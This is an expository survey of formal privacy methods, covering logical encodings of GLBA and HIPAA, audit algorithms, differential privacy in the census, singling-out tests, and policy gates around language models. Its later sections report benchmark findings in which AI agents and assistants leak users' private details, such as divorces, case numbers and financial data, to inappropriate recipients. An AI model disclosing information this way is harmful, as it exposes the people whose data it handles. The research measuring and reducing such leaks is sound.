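The formula sets no deadline, so Thursday's entry could stay open for years. The bank can always send the notice later, so an auditor cannot prove a violation from any finite log. Monday's message may also satisfy one negative norm and still break another, which requires the bank to give Alice a chance to opt out before the disclosure.

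Future duties make it harder to say whether an action complies now. Barth and colleagues defined two kinds of compliance, which Datta, Blocki and colleagues summarize in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*. An action is weakly compliant if the trace, with that action added, meets every current requirement. It is strongly compliant if the trace can also continue in a way that satisfies the whole policy. Thursday's disclosure meets both standards for the notice clause, because the bank can write to Alice on Friday. If a court had permanently barred the bank from contacting Alice or her representatives, sending her balance to Birch would still be weakly compliant, since the notice isn't due yet. It would not be strongly compliant, because the bank couldn't give the notice without breaking the court's order.

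### Formalizing two privacy laws

Barth and colleagues had translated only a few clauses each from GLBA and HIPAA. DeYoung and colleagues set out to translate everything in both laws that governs the transmission of personal information, using an extended logic they called PrivacyLFP. They covered sections 6802 and 6803 of GLBA, on disclosures and privacy notices, and seven sections of HIPAA: 164.502 (general rules), 164.506 (treatment and payment), 164.508 (patient authorization), 164.510 (disclosures that patients can object to), 164.512 (disclosures that need no permission, such as some to law enforcement), 164.514 (other requirements) and 164.524 (patients' access to their own records). The translation runs to about 120 pages, including the legal text and explanations.

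The formalization omits the remaining sections of GLBA and HIPAA because they don't regulate particular transmissions. For example, section 6801 of GLBA requires government agencies to establish "appropriate standards" for keeping customer records secure, without specifying what the standards should require. A HIPAA clause puts an organization out of compliance if it knew of a "pattern of activity" that broke a data use agreement. A program can't use either provision to decide whether to allow a given message.

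HIPAA forbids any disclosure that no clause permits, while GLBA permits any disclosure that no clause forbids. *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (2010), a companion paper by DeYoung and colleagues, counts 58 positive norms, 7 negative norms and 19 exceptions in HIPAA, and 5 negative norms and 10 exceptions in GLBA. Contextual integrity can leave a flow's appropriateness indeterminate where no norm governs it, but a formula of this kind must either permit or forbid the flow, so whoever writes it has to choose a default.

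Ordinary temporal logic orders events but doesn't measure the time between them, whereas laws set periods such as "annually" or "within 30 days". PrivacyLFP therefore attaches a clock time to each state and adds an operator that stores the current time under a name, such as x. The duty to send customers a yearly privacy notice then becomes a requirement that, for every time x during the relationship, the bank sends the notice or the relationship ends at some later time y ≤ x + 365. Unlike the notice about Birch, this one has a date after which an auditor can prove a violation. The opt-out clause, which is less definite, requires the bank to give consumers an opportunity to object before a disclosure. DeYoung and colleagues represented the minimum length of that opportunity by a constant, c, without giving it a value.

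GLBA also refers to itself. A company that receives private information from a bank may pass it to another unaffiliated company only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly. The definition of "lawful" is therefore circular and can have more than one solution. Suppose Alice has accounts at two unaffiliated banks, and each has sent her balance to the other. Each bank may now send the balance to Acme, another unaffiliated company, only if the other bank may. If nothing else prohibits the disclosure, "both may" and "neither may" are equally consistent. DeYoung and colleagues chose the most permissive solution, called the greatest fixed point, reasoning that the formula should not add restrictions that the law doesn't contain.

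Writing the clause in logic also exposed a loophole. Suppose a bank sends Alice's balance to Acme, Acme lawfully sends it to Birch, and Birch wants to send it to a third company, Cedar. The restriction covers only companies that received the information from a financial institution. Birch received it from Acme, so the restriction doesn't apply. DeYoung and colleagues wrote a replacement that traces information back to the institution where it originated, although only Congress could adopt it. Finding loopholes like this is a good reason to formalize a law even if no computer ever enforces it.

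### What the logic leaves to people

The term private(t) in the formula for the notice clause is harder to evaluate than it looks, because a bank sends emails and documents, and somebody has to determine that a particular email contains Alice's balance. DeYoung and colleagues represent this with a predicate, contains(m, q, t), which means that message m contains attribute t of person q. They leave it undefined because of the "vast complexity" of classifying raw text and rely on an oracle, in practice a person. Every clause they formalized except one depends on this predicate.

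Other predicates depend on somebody's state of mind. HIPAA lets a hospital tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects that a crime caused it. The formula includes believes-death-may-be-result-of-crime(p₁, q), where p₁ is the hospital and q the patient, but the logic cannot determine whether this is true. Without that condition, the clause would let the hospital send the police the records of anyone who had died. Predicates about professional judgment and purpose also have to be evaluated outside the logic. One GLBA exception covers disclosures that other laws specifically permit, and DeYoung and colleagues left that to an oracle as well, since they could not formalize every law and every possible judicial ruling.

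They estimated how much human work each clause would need per disclosure:

| Law | Clauses | No audit effort | Little or no effort, none of it expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLBA | 15 | 8 | 12 |
| HIPAA | 84 | 17 | 47 |

The other 37 HIPAA clauses would need substantial work by medical or legal experts. Even the "no effort" clauses depend on people having done some of the work beforehand. For example, a bank's lawyers might check one standard privacy notice, which the bank then sends to every customer. A hospital might give its information desk access only to the patient directory, so that every disclosure from the desk is for directory purposes. The counts also give every clause equal weight, although a hospital may rely on the treatment clause thousands of times a day and the suspicious-deaths clause a few times a year.

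A hospital can't always wait for a human decision before it releases a record, because the delay could harm a patient, so the later work concentrates on audits after the fact. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) describes an algorithm, reduce, that takes a policy and a log in which each basic statement is true, false or unknown. A statement may be unknown because it is subjective, concerns the future or depends on records kept elsewhere. The algorithm checks everything it can and returns a policy containing only what remains to be checked.

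Suppose a policy allows a hospital to send Alice's record to another organization only if the recipient is her doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if she has consented. The log shows that the recipient is her doctor and that she has not consented, but not whether the purpose was treatment. The algorithm reduces the policy to that one question for the auditor to answer. Garg and colleagues proved that the algorithm always finishes, and that the shorter policy is equivalent to the original for every later extension of the log and contains only statements whose truth the log leaves unknown.

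Garg and colleagues estimated that the algorithm could settle every basic statement in 17 of HIPAA's 84 clauses, and at least 80% of the statements in 24 more. Even in those 24, one unsettled statement about purpose can decide whether a disclosure was lawful. The algorithm also depends on accurate input. In one of their examples, the sender tags each message with the people and types of information it concerns, and they note that the tags may be inaccurate. If a clerk tags a psychiatric report as a billing record, a correctly working algorithm will apply the rules for billing records to it.

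Auditors still have to choose which of the remaining cases to examine. Datta and colleagues describe a method that learns from past audits how to divide a limited budget between groups of records, such as celebrities' and everyone else's. Over many rounds, the hospital's average loss provably approaches what the best fixed division would have achieved. This loss combines the cost of inspections with the damage that violations do to the hospital's reputation, so the guarantee protects patients only to the extent that violations harm the hospital. Datta and colleagues accept that legal and economic penalties are needed to ensure that they do.

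Later systems have changed when the checking happens and how much of it people do. Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, in *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies*, describe checking events as they occur. Bichhawat, in *Automating Audit with Policy Inference*, describes inferring policies from a log so that auditors have fewer entries to read, though a person still validates the results.

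### Purpose as a plan

Purpose appears in so many privacy rules that leaving it entirely to auditors gives up much of the benefit of formalization. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, propose that an action is for a purpose if a person would choose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. They model the person's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The reward measures how well the action serves the purpose. A plan σ picks an action for every state, and its value from state s is

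V(σ, s) = r(s, σ(s)) + γ × Σ Pr(s′ | s, σ(s)) × V(σ, s′)

where the sum runs over possible next states s′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. An optimal plan has the highest value. Tschantz and colleagues add that the plan must contain no redundant action, meaning one that a person could drop without loss.

Their main example is a hospital physician who sends a patient's X-ray and medical record to a private practice that he owns, which offers a special test. He says the referral was for treatment, but the auditor suspects that it was for profit. The auditor estimates how good a diagnosis each choice would be expected to produce. Here are four versions of the case with invented scores:

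| No referral | His own practice | Another specialist | Could the referral have been for treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 6 | Yes, it is the best choice |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | Yes, though the other specialist would have done as well |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | No, it adds nothing |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | No, there is a better choice |

The second row shows why Tschantz and colleagues don't require an action to be necessary. The physician needs one of the two referrals, but neither is necessary on its own. The scores are expected values, so a referral can be for treatment even if the test then fails.

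An auditor can use the model to rule a purpose out but usually not to confirm one. In the first row, a greedy physician and a conscientious one do the same thing. To rule a purpose out, the auditor must also assume that the physician plans rationally and sees the situation as the auditor does. In the last row, a physician who mistakenly believed his own test was the best would look like one who broke the law. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge further difficulties when someone pursues several purposes at once, as most people do. The model makes the auditor's reasoning explicit, which is useful in a dispute, but the scores still come from medical judgment.

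Rules about purpose were put into everyday use in a simpler form. In the retrospective talk *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Datta (2018) describes a system that automatically checked the programs behind advertising on Microsoft's search engine Bing. Engineers labeled programs with their purposes, and another tool traced types of data from one program to the next. About 200 annotations were enough to label 60% of the network. A typical rule forbade using full IP addresses for advertising but allowed shortened ones. Datta notes that these policies were "quite far from CI flow norms", since they restricted what a company does with data it already holds, not who sends what to whom.

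### Norms as inputs

Datta and his colleagues formalized the part of contextual integrity that he fairly calls its "descriptive component". The logic can state a norm in terms of the five parameters and require a flow to conform to it, but it can't express Nissenbaum's fourth thesis, under which people may ask whether the norm itself is legitimate. DeYoung and colleagues say in a footnote that by "norm" they mean a clause written as a formula, which need not capture "an appropriate social norm". In their treatment of GLBA, for example, the formula faithfully permits Birch to pass on Alice's balance, and they could call this a loophole only by comparing the clause with what they took to be its intent.

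Working from statutes also meant that the norms were already written down, unlike those of Alice's friendship with Bob. An engineer might try a rule that a friend who learns of a divorce in confidence may mention it only with permission. That would stop Bob from explaining to a worried mutual friend why Alice has stopped answering her phone or, if she collapses, from telling a doctor about the strain she is under. Each case needs an exception, and HIPAA has 19 exceptions for a much more orderly part of life. Later researchers have gathered unwritten norms with surveys, but the logic takes those norms as given, just as it does statutes.

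This limitation may be acceptable for organizations. A hospital has to obey HIPAA whether or not HIPAA is ideal, and it benefits from knowing exactly what the law requires. Barth and colleagues showed that standard procedures for temporal logic can also compare an organization's policy with a legal standard, so a hospital could find a conflict before it discloses anything.

Tschantz and Nissenbaum have tried to bring more of the theory into a formal model. According to *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, an October 2019 project note from the research network CPS-VO, they represented a context in a form similar to a Markov decision process and allowed some values to come from outside the context, to model ethical views based on duties. Earlier that year, according to CPS-VO, their working hypothesis was that a small context may take its values from the purpose of the larger one around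 it. This would give a program a standard for judging norms, but people would still have to decide what hospitals or friendships are for and how much each purpose counts.

### Rules outside the language model

Language models have made explicit rules attractive again, because a model's own decision about whether to disclose something may change when a user rephrases the request. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) places a conventional program, called a gate, between an AI assistant and an organization's documents. The policy comes from a person, organization or law with authority over the records. The gate checks the requester's role against a label on each document that gives its sensitivity and the roles allowed to see it. For sensitive records, the requester must also have an assigned relationship with the subject, so a doctor can't open the file of another doctor's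 patient. The gate never reads the request or the document. It refuses anything the policy doesn't permit, so the assistant never receives those documents and can't leak them.

Thornton and colleagues tested the gate on an artificial clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, which gives 2,520 possible pairs of requester and document. The gate matched the policy on every pair, permitting 259 and denying 2,261. They present this as a check that they built the program correctly, so any later error must come from a label.

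They then had six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, in seven configurations, write the labels. The models chose the same sensitivity level as the human author for 78% to 86% of documents, but exactly the same list of permitted roles for 23% to 80%. With these labels, the gate released between 9 and 64 of the pairs it should have denied and refused between 26 and 100 of those it should have permitted. Overall accuracy would hide much of this, since a gate that refused every request would be right 90% of the time. Labels from GPT-5.4 led to the fewest improper disclosures, 9, and the most improper refusals, 100.

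Relabeling the same documents five times with identical instructions changed between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions, depending on the configuration. A majority vote of the five labels didn't reliably help. With Anthropic's Sonnet 5, it led to 66 improper disclosures, more than any of the five attempts alone.

Thornton and colleagues conclude from this that language models can describe a document but can't decide who should receive it. The second claim is too strong, because the models received general guidance about roles but not the clinic's full policy, and a document's text often doesn't determine who may read it. A nurse from another clinic might also have written different lists. The experiment can't show how often people would disagree because, as Thornton and colleagues acknowledge, it had only one set of human labels. Newer models may make fewer mistakes where the answer can be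 worked out, but they won't be able to infer a decision that the clinic never communicated. The changes between identical runs are stronger evidence against letting a model write the policy unsupervised, because they don't depend on whose labels are right.

Thornton and colleagues suggest that a model could draft the descriptive labels while a responsible person approves the list of recipients, but they have not tested this. The arrangement suits an organization with stable roles and someone whose job is to maintain the policy.

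The gate would not have stopped Alice's assistant from sending the email to her employer. The assistant acts with her permissions, and she may read all her own messages, so the gate would correctly let the assistant read them too. Thornton and colleagues apply the gate only to what reaches the model, not to what the model later repeats. To catch the email, Alice would need a second gate on outgoing messages. That gate would have to determine whether a sentence about custody arrangements contains the attribute "divorce", a judgment that DeYoung and colleagues left to a person.

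## Joining norms to measured guarantees

A logical norm either permits a message or forbids it. Many releases of personal data fall in between, because the recipient gets a noisy count, an average or a trained model instead of anyone's record. Differential privacy measures how much such a release can reveal about one unit of data, but the mathematics doesn't determine which ε is right. Early theoretical papers suggested values such as 0.1 or 0.01, and practitioners have since preferred values from 1 to 8. Benthall and Cummings (2024), in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, propose using the norms of each context to guide the choice.

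The transmission property, a sixth parameter added to Nissenbaum's five, describes any technical processing of the information. Examples are "with public-key encryption", "with Gaussian noise of variance 1" or no protection at all. Normative conditions such as consent remain part of the transmission principle.

The addition also helps with a problem in contextual integrity. The theory usually describes a complete piece of information about one person, which either flows or doesn't. That fits a doctor reading a patient's file, but not a model trained on thousands of files or a deliberately inexact table.

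### Two ways to protect a census

Benthall and Cummings test the idea on the US census. The Constitution requires a count every ten years to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states. Public Law 94-171 requires the Census Bureau to offer states the small-area figures they need to redraw voting districts, but Title 13 of the US Code forbids any publication that would let someone identify a particular person's data.

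From 1990 to 2010 it used swapping, which exchanges the records of similar households in nearby areas before anyone adds up the tables. In 2020 it changed to differential privacy. Here is the flow of redistricting data in the six parameters:

| Parameter | 2010 and 2020 releases |
|---|---|
| Subject | Everyone living in the US |
| Sender | Census Bureau |
| Recipient | People who draw districts, and the public |
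| Information type | Race, ethnicity, age, housing type and location down to the census block |
| Transmission principle | The law compels answers, requires publication and forbids identification |
| Transmission property | 2010: swapping. 2020: differential privacy with a stated ε and δ |

The first five rows are the same for both years, so they can't show whether one method is appropriate and the other isn't. A defender of the original theory could reply that the rows don't need to show this, because the norm already forbids identification and any method that lets attackers identify people breaks it. On this view, the choice of method is a fact needed to apply the norm, not part of the norm.

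The facts about swapping are disputed too. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families reports in *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) that, in the bureau's tests on the 2010 census, an attacker could re-identify more than 52 million people by linking census records to commercial data. That is about 17% of the population. Benthall and Cummings write that the majority of Americans were at risk, which fits only the bureau's higher estimate of 179 million. That estimate assumes an attacker who already had very accurate data on everyone. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued in 2022 that the bureau's method of reconstructing records did little better than random guessing.

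### From a legal duty to an ε

Benthall and Cummings leave open which method is appropriate. They point out that "with differential privacy" is an incomplete description without a value for ε. At ε = 0 the figures would be useless for drawing districts, and with no limit on ε the bureau could publish the raw records. They leave the right value to future work. In an earlier talk with the same title, Benthall (2022) described a more ambitious plan to write down a context's purposes and society's values as assumptions and solve for the best norm.

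An invented example shows what such a solution would need. Suppose that drawing districts requires a block's population count to be within 2 people of the truth 95% of the time. With Laplace noise, this takes an ε of at least 1.5. Suppose also that people would accept a release that raised a stranger's suspicion about them from 1% to at most 10%. This allows the odds to grow by a factor of 11, so ε can be at most 2.4. Any value from 1.5 to 2.4 meets both requirements. If people would accept a rise to only 3%, ε could be at most 1.1, and no value would meet both requirements.

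The calculation is easy once someone chooses the margin of 2 people and the ceiling of 10%. Title 13 sets no such ceiling. Researchers could survey the public about where to set one, but Benthall and Cummings acknowledge that social expectations about differential privacy haven't settled, partly because many people don't understand how it works.

A census also publishes many counts about each person. If their ε values simply add, ten counts as accurate as the one in the example would need a total ε of 15. For the 2020 redistricting data, the bureau set a total ε of 19.61 (17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing units), with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. It chose this total largely for accuracy. A trial version in April 2021 had a total ε of 12.2. In areas with at least 500 people, it was meant to keep the share of the largest racial or ethnic group within five percentage points of the original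 count at least 95% of the time. The bureau raised the total after hearing from people who use the data.

At ε = 17.14, an attacker's odds on a hypothesis can grow by a factor of about 28 million, enough to turn a 1% suspicion into near certainty. Real attackers probably learn far less, because the figure is a worst-case total over many tables at every level from the nation to the block. But Benthall and Cummings say that differential privacy meets the rule against identification for "reasonably small values" of ε, and 17.14 isn't small by the standards of the NIST draft, which warns about values approaching 20. Their argument therefore doesn't show that the 2020 release met the rule.

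Critics of the new method mostly complained about accuracy instead. Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the bureau from using it, and a federal court declined to intervene that June. The state totals that decide seats in Congress contained no noise, so the dispute was about smaller areas. In *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods* (2024), Christopher Kenny and colleagues found that figures from the 2020 method, after processing, were about as accurate as swapped ones. The errors from either method were generally no larger than other errors in the census, though they could be substantial in places with few people. This weakens the case for going back to swapping, but it doesn't correct the errors in small towns' figures.

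### The ban on noise

In June 2026 the US government instead forbade both methods. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order to the agencies it oversees, took effect on June 4. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that new statistics must rely on coarsening, such as rounding or grouping ages into ranges, and, as a last resort, on suppression (withholding figures). The ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, which count as noise. The published 2020 data will not change. The bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

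The order is a norm about the transmission property itself, which answers the objection that a sixth parameter is unnecessary. Another such norm remains under the new policy. Some states share unemployment insurance records with the bureau on condition that it adds noise to the statistics it publishes from them, so the transmission principle in these agreements requires a particular transmission property. Those statistics will keep their noise until the agreements change.

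The nonprofit Data Foundation observes that the order combines an instruction about methods with a policy choice about acceptable risk. The order's declared priority is accuracy. A rounded figure has one advantage over a noisy one, since readers can see how imprecise it is. But Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, objects that taking away a tool doesn't remove the trade-off between accuracy and privacy. The bureau says that coarsening and suppression can reduce the detail it publishes, especially for small areas and groups. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, add that the order brings practice closer to the standards of the 1980 census, which the bureau has since called insufficient.

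Under the ban, the bureau also can no longer calculate privacy loss for new products, because coarsening without randomness has no finite ε to add up across tables.

### A formal test for singling out

Coarsening has its own formal standard, k-anonymity, which requires each released row to match at least k − 1 others on the attributes that might identify someone. In 2014 the group of EU regulators that preceded the EDPB advised that k-anonymity removes the risk of "singling out", which the GDPR names as one means of identifying people. Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim examined that advice in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2020).

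In Cohen and Nissim's model, an attacker sees a release and writes a description of a person. The description isolates somebody if exactly one row of the original data fits it. This can happen by luck. In a group of 365 people, "born on April 30" fits exactly one person about 37% of the time, even if the attacker has seen no data. Cohen and Nissim therefore count only descriptions so rare that a guess would almost never isolate anyone. A description that fits one person in ten million would isolate someone in that group about once in 27,000 attempts. A release allows "predicate singling out" if seeing it lets an attacker isolate someone with such rare descriptions much more often than guessing would.

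Common ways of producing k-anonymous data fail this test. Suppose a table has dozens of columns and five people share a released row. Almost nobody else in the population has the same combination of age range, region, occupation and other details. The attacker uses the whole row as a description and adds "born in the first six days of the month", which is true of about one person in five. The chance that exactly one of the five fits is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 41%.

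Cohen and Nissim draw a legal conclusion in three steps:

1. If data are anonymous under the GDPR, nobody can single out a person in them.
2. If nobody can single out a person, no attacker can do it in the model.
3. An attacker can do it in the model, so the data are not anonymous.

Only the third step rests on a theorem. The regulators' definition is about isolating records and doesn't require a name, though a lawyer could still dispute the other steps by arguing that the attacker has learned no name and may have no use for the description. The attacker in the model also knows only how attributes are distributed in the population, and real attackers often know more. The case against claiming that k-anonymity alone makes data anonymous is therefore fairly strong. It doesn't show that any particular census table is unsafe, because the attack is on released rows about individuals.

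Preventing predicate singling out is at most a necessary condition for anonymity, so the argument doesn't work in reverse. Differential privacy meets this condition for any fixed ε, provided that the dataset is large enough and δ is tiny, so the result can't help the Census Bureau choose between an ε of 1 and an ε of 17. Regulators also consider whether someone can link records or infer facts. A table showing that all 12 members of a support group are divorced may isolate nobody and still reveal that Alice, a member, is divorced. Publishing one exact count doesn't allow predicate singling out, but publishing enough of them together can.

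Cohen and Nissim could reach a firm result without settling everything that the GDPR requires. They needed only one thing that it rules out.

### PIMENTO

The census rule and the test for singling out make no distinction between recipients. Hospitals have to, since a doctor may see records that a budget analyst may not. Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury (2026), in *PIMENTO*, describe a system in which the recipient's rights change the mathematical guarantee. It works like this:

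1. An existing tool converts doctors' notes and other text into database tables.
2. A language model translates each clause of a written policy into views, which are saved database queries. Separate views select the people in each role, the information covered and the cases that meet the conditions.
3. A program checks that every clause has a view and that the clauses don't contradict one another. If the policy protects HIV status and the database records that a diagnosis determines it, the program protects the diagnosis as well.
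4. For each question, the program takes the sender, the recipient and the declared purpose, then computes the permitted data minus the forbidden data.
5. The system releases the permitted data exactly, publishes a noisy count, or does both.

Suppose a policy lets a senior physician disclose diagnoses to a resident (a doctor in training) if the physician supervises the resident and the resident is on the patient's care team. The views return only the diagnoses of patients for whom the tables confirm both conditions. The norms have the same form as those of Barth and colleagues. The language model takes no part in deciding individual requests.

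If the resident wants one count that covers all patients, the system can use what Sadia and colleagues call contextual differential privacy. Ordinary differential privacy protects against every pair of neighboring datasets. The contextual version considers only neighbors that agree on everything this recipient may see:

D ~c D′ if and only if D ~ D′ and A(D) = A(D′)

Here ~ is the ordinary relation between neighbors, c is the context of the question, and A(D) is the data that the policy authorizes in that context. Suppose there are three patients whose removal would change an answer by 10, 6 and 2. Under the ordinary relation, the noise must hide a change of 10. If the resident may already see the first two patients' diagnoses, only the third can differ between neighbors, so the noise needs to hide a change of only 2.

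This saving often disappears if new patients can join the database. An unauthorized fourth patient could change the answer by 12 without altering the authorized data, so the noise would have to cover that case too, unless the database's structure rules it out. In tests that authorized 90% of the main records, average noise fell by 56% on consumer data, 40% on health data and 11% on children's data. Sadia and colleagues had to authorize these records artificially because the real policies they used didn't create the situations that reduce noise.

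PIMENTO also reduces noise in a way that doesn't depend on norms. Several database queries can correctly answer the same question, but one row affects hundreds of results in some queries and only a few in others. In the best configuration, PIMENTO found a correct query with the lowest sensitivity in 75.3% of cases. The search had an ε of 1.6 for an artificial copy of the data, and each answer had an ε of 1. The policy determines which datasets count as neighbors but plays no role in choosing ε, so Benthall and Cummings's question remains open.

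### When the compiled norm is wrong

Sadia and colleagues prove that the views authorize exactly what the policy permits, assuming the language model translated the policy faithfully. They measured how often that assumption fails for HIPAA, CCPA (a California consumer privacy law) and COPPA, using 150 test cases for each. The first row below scores the translations against views written by hand. The other rows give the share of answers that revealed forbidden information, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the language model.

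| Measure | HIPAA | CCPA | COPPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of translation (F1) | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Leaks when the model itself applies the policy | 18.0% | 52.3% | 44.3% |
| Leaks when a trusted model first filters the text | 6.7% | 38.9% | 7.4% |
| Leaks with PIMENTO | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Leaks with PIMENTO and hand-written views | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These results favor explicit rules over asking a model to judge each request. Oddly, HIPAA has both the worst translation and no leaks. One likely reason is that PIMENTO withholds anything that no view permits, so a missing or broken view usually leads to a refusal. The leak rate doesn't count refusals to release permitted data, which can be serious when a doctor needs to see a patient's diagnosis.

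An error that permits too much is more dangerous, and contextual differential privacy makes it worse. Suppose a faulty view marks the first of the three patients as authorized when she isn't. The noise is then scaled to hide a change of 2, but her presence changes the answer by 10. With simple Laplace noise and ε = 1, she can change the probability of a result by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, instead of e. Ordinary differential privacy would have protected her regardless of the policy. Sadia and colleagues note that a hospital can limit such leaks by publishing noisy counts instead of exact data, but the full guarantee returns only if the noise doesn't depend on the faulty view.

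Even when the views are correct, the same gap appears if the resident repeats the count to someone with no right to see the first patient's diagnosis. An ordinary differentially private count protects that patient equally well no matter who hears it next. The contextual count, however, was safe to give to the resident because of what the resident was already allowed to know, and the new listener may know none of that.

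Other inputs also have to be right. The program can't check whether a declared purpose is true. When information implies a secret, the program protects it only if someone has recorded the connection. The hospital example in the paper links HIV status to diagnoses but not to medication, which can reveal it just as clearly. The unit of privacy is one row in a private table, so a patient with five visits may count as five units.

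Sadia and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing a policy doesn't make it "ethically appropriate". If a hospital's policy let budget analysts see every patient's HIV status, PIMENTO could translate it perfectly and release the data without breaking any guarantee.

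## Language models as judges of appropriate flow

PIMENTO applies rules written before the request arrives. Another approach is to describe the situation to a language model and let it judge whether the information should be shared, so nobody has to foresee that a mutual friend will ask Bob why Alice has stopped answering her phone. Models learn from a lot of text about friends, illnesses and confidences, so they may judge such a case much as a sensible person would.

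Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes a tool called PrivacyChecker that works this way. Before an AI agent sends a message, the tool has the model follow these steps:

1. List the information flows, with the sender, recipient, subject, information type and transmission principle of each.
2. Decide whether to allow or withhold each flow, and give a reason.
3. Apply any extra rules, such as keeping phone numbers private.
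4. Write the message without the withheld information.

For the email about Thursday, step 1 should find that Alice's employer would learn about her absence and her divorce. Step 2 should allow the email to mention the absence but not the divorce. The prompt doesn't state the norm behind this decision, so the model has to recall that employers need to know when staff are away but seldom need to know about their marriages. Each step can fail separately. A model may misidentify the recipient, recall a norm from the wrong setting, or reach the right verdict and then write a message that ignores it.

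### Answers and actions

ConfAIde, a benchmark that Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues published in 2023, has four levels. Models first rate how sensitive a type of information is, then judge particular flows of it. At the third level they handle stories in which one of three people has a secret, and at the fourth they must summarize a meeting, leaving out a secret but keeping what everyone needs to know. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information 39% of the time. It also describes CI-Bench, a set of 44,000 artificial dialogues from 2024. Models usually understood the context of a dialogue but had trouble when it covered several topics or moved between contexts.

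PrivacyLens (Shao et al., 2024) tests whether a model's answers about which disclosures are acceptable match what it discloses when acting as an agent. It starts from 493 short descriptions of sensitive information flows, drawn from US regulations, privacy research and crowdsourcing. It expands each description into a story, and then into a record of an agent's work up to the point where the model being tested has to act. The answers did not reliably predict the actions, and leading models leaked private information in more than a quarter of interactions. One likely reason is that a question draws attention to the disclosure, whereas an agent writing an email has to notice the problem unprompted.

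PrivacyChecker prompts the model to judge whether sharing information is appropriate before it acts. On PrivacyLens, this reduced the leak rate from 33% to 8% with GPT-4o and from 36% to 7% with DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft also converted the benchmark into live tests, in which agents used real tools such as Gmail. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 leaked information, first with a general instruction to be discreet and then with PrivacyChecker.

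| Test | General instruction | PrivacyChecker |
|---|---|---|
| Two tools, prepared record | 17.4% | 7.3% |
| Two tools, live | 24.3% | 6.7% |
| Three tools, prepared record | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Three tools, live | 28.6% | 16.7% |

Moving to live tools made leaks more common with the general instruction. PrivacyChecker prevented most of that increase, but it helped less when the task needed a third tool. About one live case in six still leaked with PrivacyChecker.

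### Secrets in a long memory

Assistants increasingly store what users tell them and draw on it in later conversations. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) uses ten fictional users with about 147 personal details each. For each user, models had to write messages for about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease, with all the user's details in the prompt. The same detail could be necessary for one task and improper to share in another.

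Each model attempted each task five times. The violation score is the share of details that the model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them. Completeness is the share of necessary details that it included.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
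| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

A score of 25% can arise even when far fewer than a quarter of messages leak. If a model reveals a detail with probability p in each message, the chance of at least one leak in n messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A typical detail was improper in about 26 of the 46 tasks, which gives about 130 chances to leak it over five attempts. If the chances were independent and equally likely, a p of only 0.2% would produce GPT-5's score. The measure is strict, but it suits secrets because a single message can reveal Alice's divorce to her employer.

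With one attempt per task, GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Five attempts at each task raised the figure to 25.1%. It would have stayed at 9.6% if the model had leaked the same details every time, and reached about 40% if every detail had been equally likely to leak and the attempts had been independent. Whether the model leaks a given detail therefore depends partly on chance, even when the prompt is identical.

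Models often chose the right subject but the wrong level of detail. In one task, the user had to tell a benefits coordinator at work about a change in circumstances. The coordinator may well have needed to know about the divorce, but the model also included the court's case number, which was unnecessary. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial details it needed, but also revealed 14% of those it should have withheld.

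Instructing GPT-5 to share only what was strictly necessary reduced violations but also made the model omit more of the necessary details. Larger versions of Qwen-3 did better, but the gains leveled off. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced violations with almost no loss of completeness, so this is the most promising of the three remedies.

These failures concern clear cases. GPT-5 labeled the details while taking on three different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers scored only the details on which all its answers agreed. In a typical task, about 56 of the 147 details had no agreed label and didn't count. It is also an open question whether a model's labels are norms at all. The scoring counted a detail only if the message stated it in full, so a message that only hinted at the divorce would have passed. The results may be difficult to reproduce because a large part of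 the published dataset has no labels, as *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out.

### Information about several people

Bob's messages about the custody of Alice's children concern Alice, the children and perhaps their father. Hussain and colleagues wrote 97 scenarios about such shared information, including group photos, contact lists and meeting notes. They asked eight open models nine questions about each scenario, in five different wordings. Six of the eight recognized more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to several people.

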